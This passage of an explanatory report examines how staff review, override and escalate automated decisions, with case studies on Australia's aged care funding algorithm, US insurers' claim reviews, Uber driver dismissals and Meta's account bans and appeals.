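With no extra work (C = 0), the reviewer overrides the software whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If B is 20 minutes and the form takes 8, the threshold rises to 70%, so a reviewer who is 65% sure that a refusal is wrong will still let it stand. If the form takes 20 minutes, overriding isn't worthwhile even when the reviewer is certain the refusal is wrong. Conscientious staff will not calculate like this, but the extra work still discourages them from overriding.

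In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment with 2,784 people, participants engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. This supports the idea, but they were labelling data rather than deciding people's cases, and the extra work was making a correction rather than giving a reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

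Extra work does not stop everyone from overriding a system. In Allegheny County, staff decided against investigating about a third of the reports flagged as mandatory, although each of those decisions needed a supervisor's approval. The extra work may also be useful. If people often override a good system for bad reasons, as Green found with judges, having to write the reason down might make them think again.

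The fairest solution is for the outcome, not the software's recommendation, to determine when an officer must give a reason. A council could ask for two sentences whenever an officer refuses a grant. Officers would then have no incentive to agree with the software, and the tenant would get a reason written by a person. But if the form offers a ready-made sentence for agreeing, officers can go back to accepting the recommendation with a click.

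### What to tell staff

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions were right. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of general teaching about AI and still followed planted errors. Staff probably need shorter, more specific information about the system they use: its purpose, its known failures, what information it lacks and how to report a fault.

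The council that wrongly refused the tenant might give its officers this note:

> This software works out a tenant's average pay over three months and recommends refusal if it is above £1,800 a month. It saves you the arithmetic, but you decide whether the tenant qualifies. One-off payments such as back pay or a bonus do not count towards the limit, but the software cannot tell them from ordinary wages. We checked 200 of its recommended refusals last spring and found 18 mistakes, 14 of them for this reason. It does not use payslips, letters from tenants or self-employed earnings, so check these before you refuse anyone. If a figure looks wrong, correct the case and ring the systems desk the same day, even if you do not know the cause. The desk can pause refusals and will tell you what it finds.

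The numbers are invented, but real ones would show officers where to look, whereas a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" gives them nothing to check. The note also has to state which mistakes matter most. The EDPS recommends telling staff whether to watch more closely for false alarms or for missed cases, and giving them criteria for decisions with no clear right answer.

Staff should also work through some real failures during training, since the EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. It makes sense to do this early because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A new officer who sees only correct recommendations in the first week is much like the radiologists after their first ten mammograms.

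Reporting errors matters even where staff are good at correcting individual cases. The Allegheny staff worked around many wrong scores, apparently without realising the software had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have spotted the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score, although staff might then have trusted that data and stopped opening the original records. A missing record looks like a single odd case to one officer, but if ten officers report one to the same desk in a week, the desk has good reason to suspect the software.

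## Giving staff the power and time to change a decision or pass it up

A reviewer who recognises a mistake still needs the authority to change the decision and enough time to read the case. A reviewer who lacks either needs somebody to pass the case to. In Australia's aged care system, trained assessors know about the software and usually speak to the people it classifies, but they cannot change a result they think is wrong.

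### An assessment that the assessor cannot correct

The Australian government pays for help at home through its Support at Home programme. Since November 2025 it has set each person's funding with the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An assessor visits or calls the person and enters details of their health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. A second official, the assessment delegate, signs off the result.

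The eight funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can change funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

The department's May 2025 guidance let assessors accept or adjust the aged care assessment tool's results, HelloCare (2025) reports. The department removed this override before the tool went live, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department says the tool is not AI because it applies fixed rules. The decision is automated either way, and the distinction makes little difference to someone placed at the wrong level.

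According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the delegate formally decides the funding level but must use the method that the rules prescribe, which for Support at Home is the algorithm. The department's manual for delegates, *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), has a section on editing a recommended classification, but being able to edit one doesn't give delegates the legal power to depart from the rules.

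Assessors can still change the information they entered, so an assessor who is sure that the level is too low may be tempted to describe the person as frailer than they are. That might get the person the right funding, but it would put false information on their record and hide the algorithm's failure from the department. The department has also blamed assessors for inappropriate results. The independent MP Monique Ryan told The Medical Republic that this "missed the point" (*DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*).

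Liao counts 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, against 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. People withdrew 215, the department found that 102 had no legal standing, and 65 are unexplained. In the other 224 cases, the department upheld the original decision in 92 and changed or set it aside in 132, or 59%. That is not an error rate for the algorithm, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and some of the mistakes were in the assessor's information.

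### The case for making everyone follow the same rules

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, defended the design in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). Rae said that a qualified person carries out the assessment and the software only applies the rules, which have to be the same for everyone. Otherwise two people with identical needs could get different funding because one had a more generous assessor. The budget is also limited, so money given to one person through a lenient override is not available to someone else.

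The other argument for removing the override was speed. Some people had once waited ten months for an assessment, and Rae said the median wait was now under a month. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), records a backlog of about 113,150 people in October 2025. But removing the override probably did little to shorten waits, since an assessor who has already spent an hour with someone needs only a few more minutes to explain why the level is wrong.

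The argument about fairness is stronger, but it depends on whether the rules measure need well. The Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence that anyone has tested whether the funding levels match the care people turn out to need. Instead, experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for. The tool also combines 11 separate questionnaires, each with its own errors. If the rules systematically underrate a condition, applying them consistently gives everyone with that condition too little.

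Motor neurone disease, which can destroy a person's ability to move within months, appears to have been such a condition. Liao reports that on 3 June 2026 the government created a priority route for people with the disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases.

Letting staff override decisions with written reasons would make decisions somewhat less consistent, but the department could limit this by comparing how often different organisations use the override and re-checking a sample. If staff have no way to record their disagreements, the department can't learn from them.

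### The referral route

In early July the Senate passed an opposition bill to let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result. Only Labor, the governing party, voted against it, according to The Weekly Source (2026). Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae promised the government would devise its own solution.

Under Rae's proposal, a delegate who accepts the assessor's information but thinks the resulting level doesn't meet the person's needs could refer the case to the System Governor. The System Governor is the Secretary, the department's most senior official, and would have some discretion over the outcome. The person and their family could not start a referral, but they could still ask for an ordinary review.

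Rae could not yet say exactly what would trigger a referral, and promised only that the process would be rapid. The existing review takes 90 days. Rae said people whom the tool had already classified should have a new assessment, which would put them through the same algorithm again.

Rae expected few referrals because only about 1,300 people, or half a percent, had sought a review after 260,000 assessments between September and March. But as with HMRC's complaints, a low number is weak evidence that errors are rare, particularly as families often don't know how the tool reached its result. Delegates, who see every case, might disagree with the tool far more often. The department could find out by asking them to record the level they would choose for a random sample of people before they see the tool's result.

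The route also relies on the organisations that carry out assessments, which have five-year contracts with the department worth A$1.5 billion in total. An organisation that often refers cases is telling its main customer that the customer's tool is wrong. Some may hesitate to refer cases unless the department makes clear that referrals will not count against them.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) says he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes the report's conclusion that the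 department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created.

The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, the report also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. That weakens the department's case, which depends on qualified people supplying the information. It also complicates the case for an override, because an unqualified assessor's judgement may be no better than the algorithm's.

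The report found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One was to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and give people a way to seek review. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

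One complaint in the report came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. She faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite her considerable needs, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). A delay that long can cause harm that a later correction won't repair.

The investigation's report is strong evidence that staff lacked the power to correct errors, but weak evidence about how many errors there were, because the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. MND Australia had warned in April, in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), that an inquiry focused on complaints might miss the algorithm itself.

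The main one of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The ministers, Rae and the health minister Mark Butler, accepted that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and said they would consider the report carefully. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

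Anderson doubted that the route announced in July would be enough. In November a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. A route to the Secretary is better than none and may suit rare cases where the rules need an exception. It seems needlessly slow for ordinary mistakes, because the delegate already has the file, while somebody more senior must start from the beginning.

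### Staff who can say no but rarely do

The aged care delegates lack a legal power. Staff elsewhere have formally had the power, but targets or workloads have apparently made it hard to use.

naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, manages rehabilitation for older patients after they leave hospital. It used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need to stay in a nursing home. In November 2023 the news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews, that naviHealth had set its staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction, and that those who missed it risked discipline or dismissal. Patients' families sued the same month, alleging that the company used the algorithm to cut off care that patients were entitled to. UnitedHealth denies this. It says that the tool is a guide and that coverage decisions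 follow the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

If the target was reported accurately, it left case managers almost no room for judgement. One percent of a predicted 20-day stay is under five hours. Even if naviHealth measured only the average, a case manager with 50 such patients would have had ten extra days to share among them, and one patient with a slow-healing hip could use up all ten.

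Doctors at Cigna, another American insurer, allegedly spent too little time on claims to review them properly. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's software compared claims with a list of approved combinations of tests and diagnoses, and passed the mismatches to company doctors, who rejected them in batches without opening the patients' files. According to ProPublica, the doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this account, saying that the software only sorts routine claims to speed up payment, does not use AI, and runs after patients have been treated. But patients can still end up with the bill, and a doctor cannot consider whether a test was necessary in about a second.

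Drivers from the UK and Portugal lost their Uber accounts after the company's software flagged them for possible fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had looked into each case and that two employees had to agree before it dismissed a driver. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than "a purely symbolic act". It treated the dismissals as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber had given the court too little information about the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers first. Uber maintained that people had made the decisions.

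The ruling matters to any organisation that relies on a second person to approve decisions, because the second approval adds little if both people see only the same fraud flag. To defend its reviewers in court, an organisation needs records of what they read, what they were free to decide and how often they disagreed with the software's output.

### How many reviewers it takes

An organisation can calculate whether its staff have time to review cases. Suppose it makes 10,000 automated decisions a month and a proper review takes eight minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 1,333 hours. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for casework after leave, meetings and training, the organisation needs about 11 reviewers.

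With three reviewers it has 360 hours, or about two minutes a case. Training cannot reduce eight minutes of reading to two, so the reviewers must skip documents, fall behind or approve what the software recommends.

The organisation could instead send reviewers only the 20% of cases in which the software is least certain. Reviewing these takes about 267 hours, which three people can manage. But software can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty, as in Sharna Vincent's child benefit case. Software that applies a fixed rule, like the aged care tool, may not produce a measure of certainty.

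In an invented example, 500 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, with 200 errors among the 2,000 least certain cases and 300 among the other 8,000. It makes sense to review the uncertain cases first because their error rate is much higher (10% against 3.75%). But reviewers who see only those cases can catch at most 200 of the 500 errors. The three reviewers have 93 hours left, enough to read a random sample of 700 from the other 8,000.

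| Plan | Cases reviewed | Minutes per case | Hours a month | Reviewers | Errors within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything properly | 10,000 | 8 | 1,333 | 11 | 500 |
| Review everything with three people | 10,000 | 2 | 360 | 3 | 500, but many missed in the rush |
| Review the least certain 20% | 2,000 | 8 | 267 | 2 to 3 | 200 |
| Review the least certain 20% and a random 700 | 2,700 | 8 | 360 | 3 | About 226 |

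The random sample gives reviewers only about 26 more errors to find, but it lets the organisation estimate how many it is missing. If reviewers recognise all 26, the organisation can infer around 300 errors among the confident decisions, and probably between 190 and 410. It then has a reason to hire more people or fix the software. Without the sample, it might assume that the confident decisions were nearly all correct.

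These figures give every case equal weight. An organisation that cannot review everything would do better to review all the decisions that could leave someone without their home or medical care, regardless of the software's certainty, and sample the rest. It could also automate only the approvals. If 7,000 of the 10,000 decisions are approvals, properly reviewing the 3,000 refusals takes 400 hours, which requires a little over three reviewers.

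### Rules for passing up a case

Even with enough time, a caseworker will meet cases that they can't or shouldn't settle alone. Instructions to "escalate where appropriate" leave them to guess when that is and who will answer. The council that pays rent grants might give its caseworkers these rules instead:

| Trigger | Example | Who receives it | Reply due | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
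| Evidence conflicts with the output | A letter from the employer says August's pay included a one-off sum, but the payslip doesn't show it | Senior grants officer | Two working days | The caseworker decides on the evidence |
| The person is vulnerable | The tenant is in hospital and has not answered the council's letters | Safeguarding lead | One working day | The grant continues |
| The harm would be hard to undo | The tenant will be evicted on Friday if the rent is late | Duty manager | Same day | The grant continues |
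| The system may be faulty | Three tenants with back pay have had refusals this week | Systems desk | Same day | The council holds similar refusals |

The council should name a person and a deputy for each role, because people sharing an inbox can each assume that somebody else has replied. Whoever receives the case also needs the power to change the outcome. Like the aged care delegates, a senior officer who can only send the case back to the software lacks that power.

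The default in the last column matters most when the office is busy. Without one, an unanswered escalation usually leaves the software's decision in force, so the organisation's delay harms the person affected. Continuing to pay will sometimes give money to people who aren't entitled to it. But if a wrong refusal does twice as much harm as a wrong payment, paying is the better default whenever the chance that the tenant is entitled is above one in three. The chance will often be higher than that when a caseworker has evidence that contradicts the software's decision. In aged care, a person could temporarily receive the level the delegate proposed if the Secretary missed the deadline. The government would need to set aside money for this, which would also give it a reason to answer on time.

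Escalation takes staff time too. If caseworkers escalate 5% of 10,000 cases a month and each takes a senior colleague 40 minutes, that is 333 hours a month, or almost three more full-time people. A manager who has not planned for this will soon discourage escalations. Caseworkers can save time by correcting plain errors themselves, such as a misread payslip, and escalating only when there is real doubt or the stakes are high.

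Caseworkers also need to know that disagreeing will not damage their careers. The organisation should not set targets for how often they agree with the software, or count time spent on an escalation against their productivity. Managers can judge the quality of a caseworker's overrides by having a colleague re-check a sample without seeing who decided what. This also catches caseworkers who override good decisions out of prejudice or carelessness. If a senior officer rejects an escalation, they should write down why and leave the caseworker's view on the file, where an appeal reviewer can find it.

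### One wrong decision or a faulty system

A caseworker who escalates a case wants a different decision for one person. Someone who reports a fault wants the organisation to find out whether the software is treating many people wrongly, and to stop it if so. Escalated cases and fault reports need to go to different people, because a senior grants officer can restore one tenant's money but probably can't pause the software. The systems desk can do that, but it shouldn't decide who gets a grant.

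Organisations that only handle cases individually can keep correcting the same error for months. If delegates keep referring people with the same condition, the problem is in the rules, even if Rae is right to call the people the aged care tool fails "outliers". The Ombudsman found that the department made too little use of complaints to detect such problems, according to Social Mag. The Secretary's office could avoid repeating this mistake by recording the condition and the disputed rule in every referral and checking for patterns each week.

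Some faults are almost impossible to see from one file. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* reports that another Australian department unlawfully cancelled 1,009 benefits after failing to update a system when the law changed. A caseworker who checked one of those cancellations against the system's requirements might have found nothing wrong.

Caseworkers should therefore be able to report a suspected fault without proving it. A useful report needs only the case number, the output, the evidence that contradicts it and whether the caseworker has seen the same thing before. The desk then decides whether to pause the affected decisions while it investigates. Pausing may make people wait longer for an approval, so the desk should hold only refusals if it can separate them from approvals.

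The caseworker should still escalate the tenant's case the same day, because the rent is due on Friday. Repairing the software may take weeks and usually changes only future decisions.

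## How content moderators hand cases up and reverse bans

Large social media companies make so many decisions about posts and accounts that software often acts before anyone on staff has looked. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell writes that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, disables billions of accounts a year. McConnell sits on the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions independently. Spending five minutes on each of a billion bans a year would take about 83 million hours, which is the work of about 58,000 reviewers each doing 120 hours of casework a month.

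In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, who have worked professionally on platform safety, point out that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second. They would require human review only for permanent bans of established accounts run by real people. A platform that follows this advice still has to get the right cases to a reviewer in time.

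### From detection to restoration

Software scans new posts and accounts, compares them with material the platform has already banned, and estimates how likely each is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the platform can remove the post or disable the account without human review. Users also report things the software missed. Less certain cases and many user reports go into a queue for front-line moderators, who apply written rules. They can pass difficult cases to specialists, who may know the local language and politics or how to assess a threat.

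| Step | What happens | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software flags a post or account, or a user reports it | Only the user who reports it |
| Immediate action | The platform removes the post or disables the account | Nobody, although staff set the level of certainty required |
| Front-line queue | A moderator applies the written rules | A moderator, often with little context |
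| Specialist escalation | An expert team looks at the wider account and the risk | Specialists, if someone sends them the case |
| Appeal | The platform reconsiders the decision | Sometimes a person, sometimes only software |
| Restoration | The platform restores the post or account and removes any penalty | Whoever has the power to change the decision |

The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture showing leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. After two users reported the account, a front-line human reviewer decided that the picture broke Meta's rules, and Meta disabled the account in February 2026. The owner had posted nothing else and did not appeal. Meta asked the Board to examine the case because the company finds it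 hard to judge from a name and a picture what someone intends to do with an account.

Restoration is the step most likely to go wrong after a case seems closed. CTV News reported in 2025 that Meta repeatedly disabled and reactivated one man's 16-year-old account over two weeks, then told him it could do nothing more to prevent this. The account stayed disabled. If a platform restores an account without clearing whatever triggered the ban, the same software can ban it again.

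A company can restore accounts faster when one fault affects many at once, because if it can identify them all, it doesn't have to wait for each owner to appeal. Tumblr, a blogging platform owned by Automattic, banned accounts by mistake in March 2026 and quickly reversed the bans.

### Strikes and immediate bans

The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, describes the two ways Meta can reach a permanent ban. Under the strikes system, Meta removes a post that breaks the rules and may record a strike against the account. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and further strikes bring longer restrictions. Meta bans the account when it reaches a set number of standard strikes or a separate number of severe ones. Strikes expire after a year.

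The other route to a ban needs only one violation, if Meta considers it "egregious". Examples include child sexual exploitation, serious threats of violence, human exploitation and dealing in high-risk drugs. Meta told the Board that it assesses these cases individually, considering factors such as the user's behaviour and recent activity. This suggests human review, but the Board also warned about the consequences of automated errors on this route. Users banned this way generally cannot tell whether a person was involved.

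Strikes can also mislead the staff who handle later cases. When someone reports a whole account to Meta, reviewers look at its name, picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts. Suppose software has mistaken a painter's work for pornography five times and recorded a strike each time. A moderator who doesn't know that software imposed the strikes may take them for five real offences. To avoid this, the platform could mark each strike with who or what imposed it and whether a person has checked it.

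### The threats that two complaints uncovered

The Board's June decision was its first on a disabled account. In 2025 Meta permanently banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. The case covered five of his posts, which Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) dates to between December 2024 and July 2025. Two showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. A third used a sexual slur against her and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. A fourth used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The fifth showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for them to be deported.

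The journalist told the Board that the man had a history of violence, had stalked her offline and had prompted many threats from his followers. Meta did not promptly review either bullseye. The journalist complained directly to people she knew at Meta, who escalated her complaint to internal teams. Those teams removed the post with the sexual slur and gave the account a strike, but did not act on the bullseyes. Meta identified the threats and banned the account, along with others linked to the same man, only after a second escalation.

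The strikes system had not stopped him either. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the restrictions only blocked live broadcasts, and he made the threats in ordinary posts. When the specialists finally reviewed the account, it was just short of the number of strikes that triggers an automatic ban.

The Board agreed with the permanent ban. It found that the bullseyes were credible threats to shoot the journalist, that they contributed nothing to public debate, and that the man had ignored repeated warnings. But it was seriously concerned that the journalist had needed friends inside the company, because a user without such connections would have had no recourse. The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the man, since earlier action might have given him more chances to understand the rules and change his behaviour.

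The Board criticised Meta for giving reviewers no clear framework for deciding when a safety risk justifies an immediate ban, so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. It also criticised Meta's public explanations as scattered and sometimes contradictory. One page sets the threshold for a 30-day block on creating content at five strikes, and another sets it at ten. The Board also objected that Instagram has no penalty between a block on live broadcasting and a permanent ban. It suggested making an account read-only for a fixed period, which would have stopped this user from posting.

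The Board's approval is weak evidence that Meta's bans are generally correct, because Meta chose to refer the case and the threats were unusually clear. The decision is more useful for showing that Meta's ordinary system did not bring a threat to specialists who could recognise it once they looked at it properly.

### What the Board asked platforms to do

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, and they give an unusually direct view of what banned users experience. Many commenters did not understand why they had lost their accounts, or said that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation. Some could not appeal, and others had their appeals refused within moments. People with a grievance are much more likely to comment, so the number of comments does not show how many bans are wrong.

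The Board responded with principles for all social media companies. Users should learn which rule they broke, what part automation played in the review and the penalty, and whether a government asked for the ban. They should be able to see this information and appeal even after losing access to the account. The appeal should let them explain their side in writing, for example that a post was satire or news reporting.

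The Board also objected to platforms putting the same information through the same automated process on appeal and expecting a different result. It is open to AI in appeals, since better software could take a user's written explanation into account, but it asks platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially for immediate bans. If software decides which cases are edge cases, it may miss some, because it can give a wrong decision a high confidence score. A platform could avoid this by having a person review every appeal against an immediate ban of an established account.

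Meta had not formally responded when WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* covered the decision, and the station reported that Meta had 60 days to do so. Meta could comply with the ruling without changing its system, because the Board upheld the ban and, since the case was a pilot, issued principles instead of formal recommendations. Meta has continued to cooperate with the Board by referring the Iron Guard case. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, but banned users still cannot bring their own cases to it.

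McConnell gives Meta credit for an AI support assistant, launched earlier in 2026, that can explain why the company removed a post and track an appeal. The assistant could clear up much of the confusion over rules, but it cannot correct a wrongful ban unless it can change the decision or refer the case to someone who can.

### Appeals closed within minutes

On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, found that Meta had disabled her 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC. She appealed, and within minutes she learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again. She suspects that someone had tried to hack her account, but nobody outside Meta knows whether the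 ban was a mistake.

Ault then opened a new Instagram account and paid US$14.99 for a month of Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support. She reached another chatbot, which closed her request. Meta's page lists contact with a human agent only for plans costing $149.99 and $499.99 a month, according to *Meta a supprimé tous ses comptes Facebook et Instagram*. Some people who commented on the Oversight Board's case had also opened new accounts to pay for support, having no other way to get help. They lost those accounts too, because Meta forbids banned users from opening another.

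Many of the people who regained their accounts had gone to a reporter. Meta banned a girl who used Instagram to show her dogs, accusing her of child sexual exploitation. When CBS News looked into the ban, Meta apologised and told the family "We got this wrong", according to *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. Two other women in Maryland regained their accounts after WMAR-2 News contacted Meta. More than 500 people complained to the BBC in 2025, and Meta frequently reversed bans when the broadcaster raised individual cases, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*.

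A call from a newsroom got someone with authority to look at these users' cases, as friends at Meta had done for the threatened journalist. These reversals strongly suggest that the ordinary appeal process misses errors a careful person can see. They do not show how common such errors are, because reporters choose the cases that look most unjust.

Political accounts can attract attention even when their owners don't seek it. In October 2026 Meta apologised for disabling the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Donald Trump. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its unexplained bans often affect queer and progressive accounts. A banned person may be unable to tell whether a classifier made a mistake or the policy is biased, which is another reason for the platform to disclose how it reached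 the decision.

### Meta's defence

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in January 2025 that one or two in every ten content removals in December 2024 might have been wrong, and that the company was often too slow to help people who had wrongly lost access. By May 2025, Meta was reporting that it had roughly halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, according to SmarterArticles.

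In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's claim that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. When the New York Times asked about five banned accounts, Meta replied that its older tools had banned all of them.

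The new tools may well make better initial decisions, but a 13% improvement still leaves 87 of every 100 mistakes, and the people affected still need an appeal that works. It is also unclear whether the 13% covers permanent bans, which harm a user far more than a deleted post does when they are made by mistake.

Meta also has fewer people to receive escalated cases. Its moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in its March report to about 5,900 in its latest one, according to Social Media Today, a cut of 23%. Better software could justify a smaller front-line queue, but it would make sense to move some of the time saved to appeals and serious threats.

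Meta also has a good reason not to restore accounts for everyone who asks. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used its customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A person who reviews a ban after a suspected hack must work out who owns the account as well as who broke the rules. This takes longer than checking a single post, so an answer within minutes is less reassuring.

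### Why a good detector can ban so many innocent people

When an offence is rare, even extremely accurate software can be wrong about most of the accounts it bans. In an invented example, a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to people sharing child abuse material. The software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 innocent accounts.

| | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
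|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Innocent | 99,990,000 | 0.01% | 9,999 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | | 18,999 |

About 53% of the flagged accounts are innocent. If the platform automatically bans every flagged account, it will falsely accuse almost 10,000 account holders of serious offences. If a person first spends ten minutes reviewing each flag, the reviews will take about 3,170 hours, or a month's work for 26 reviewers. A large platform can't realistically review every ban, but reviewing the rarest and most serious accusations against established accounts may be quite practical.

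Human review before the ban will not catch every mistake. Moderators may trust the flag, and looking at this material can be distressing. Even so, a reviewer should be able to recognise many errors like the one involving the girl and her dogs.

### What the published figures count

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports the most encouraging figures on how often appeals correct decisions. In the two years since the Digital Services Act took effect, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%).

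Different publishers measure quite different things:

| Figure | Divided by | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% reversed, all platforms | Decisions that users appealed inside the platform | Mistakes without an appeal |
| 42% approved, Tumblr | All appeals by affected users, including duplicates | The share is 47% without duplicates |
| 59% overturned, Appeals Centre Europe | Disputes in which the outside body could review the content | Most disputes never reached this stage |
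| Under 0.1% removed wrongly, Meta | Everything people posted | The share of removals that were wrong |

The Tumblr figures come from Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* and cover the second half of 2025. Automattic approved 3,488 appeals, rejected 3,935 and classed 865 as duplicates. The success rate is about 47% excluding duplicates and 42% including them.

Meta's choice of denominator makes a much larger difference. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram. People produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so a rate below 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals. Suppose people post 200 billion items and Meta removes one billion, 100 million of them wrongly. Meta could truthfully report that it wrongly removed 0.05% of content, even though 10%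 of its removals were mistakes. Neither figure would count wrongly disabled accounts.

A quarterly average can hide a short spike in wrongly removed posts. Meta disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025, although its error rate was otherwise steady.

Handling times are just as hard to compare. Automattic's *Report Appeals* uses a median in hours, while Appeals Centre Europe publishes an average in days. If nine appeals take an hour each and the tenth takes 991 hours, about six weeks, the median is one hour and the average is 100. A short median is also weak evidence of a good process, because a platform could shorten it by refusing appeals within minutes. A platform should publish separate times for upheld and rejected appeals, and count an upheld appeal as finished only when the user has the account back.

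### Disputes that platforms do not answer

EU users can take a dispute to a certified outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the largest sets of these cases. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes and made over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. After reviewing the content, it overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193, an overturn rate of 59%.

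That rate includes complaints that a platform had left harmful posts up. The centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave posts up, 52% of decisions to remove posts and 35% of account suspensions. The suspension figure comes from fewer than 150 cases, so it is a poor estimate for suspensions in general, but it suggests that platforms have a defensible reason for many of them.

In the other 7,378 disputes, most of them about suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content. After waiting 30 days, the centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour. Counting these decisions as overturned cases would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but the centre sensibly keeps them separate because nobody has judged whether the platform was right.

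Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%. The dispute centre reports that platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, and sometimes send only the text of the user's profile. Its decisions are not binding, so a platform that ignores a dispute formally loses but can keep the ban. This gives platforms an incentive not to respond, since sending the evidence would require them to defend their decision, even though EU law requires them to engage with these bodies in good faith.

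The centre also cannot hear cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, which come up in many of the complaints about Meta. If Meta bans a parent's account over an innocent family photo, that parent may have the strongest reason to seek an outside opinion but be unable to get one there.

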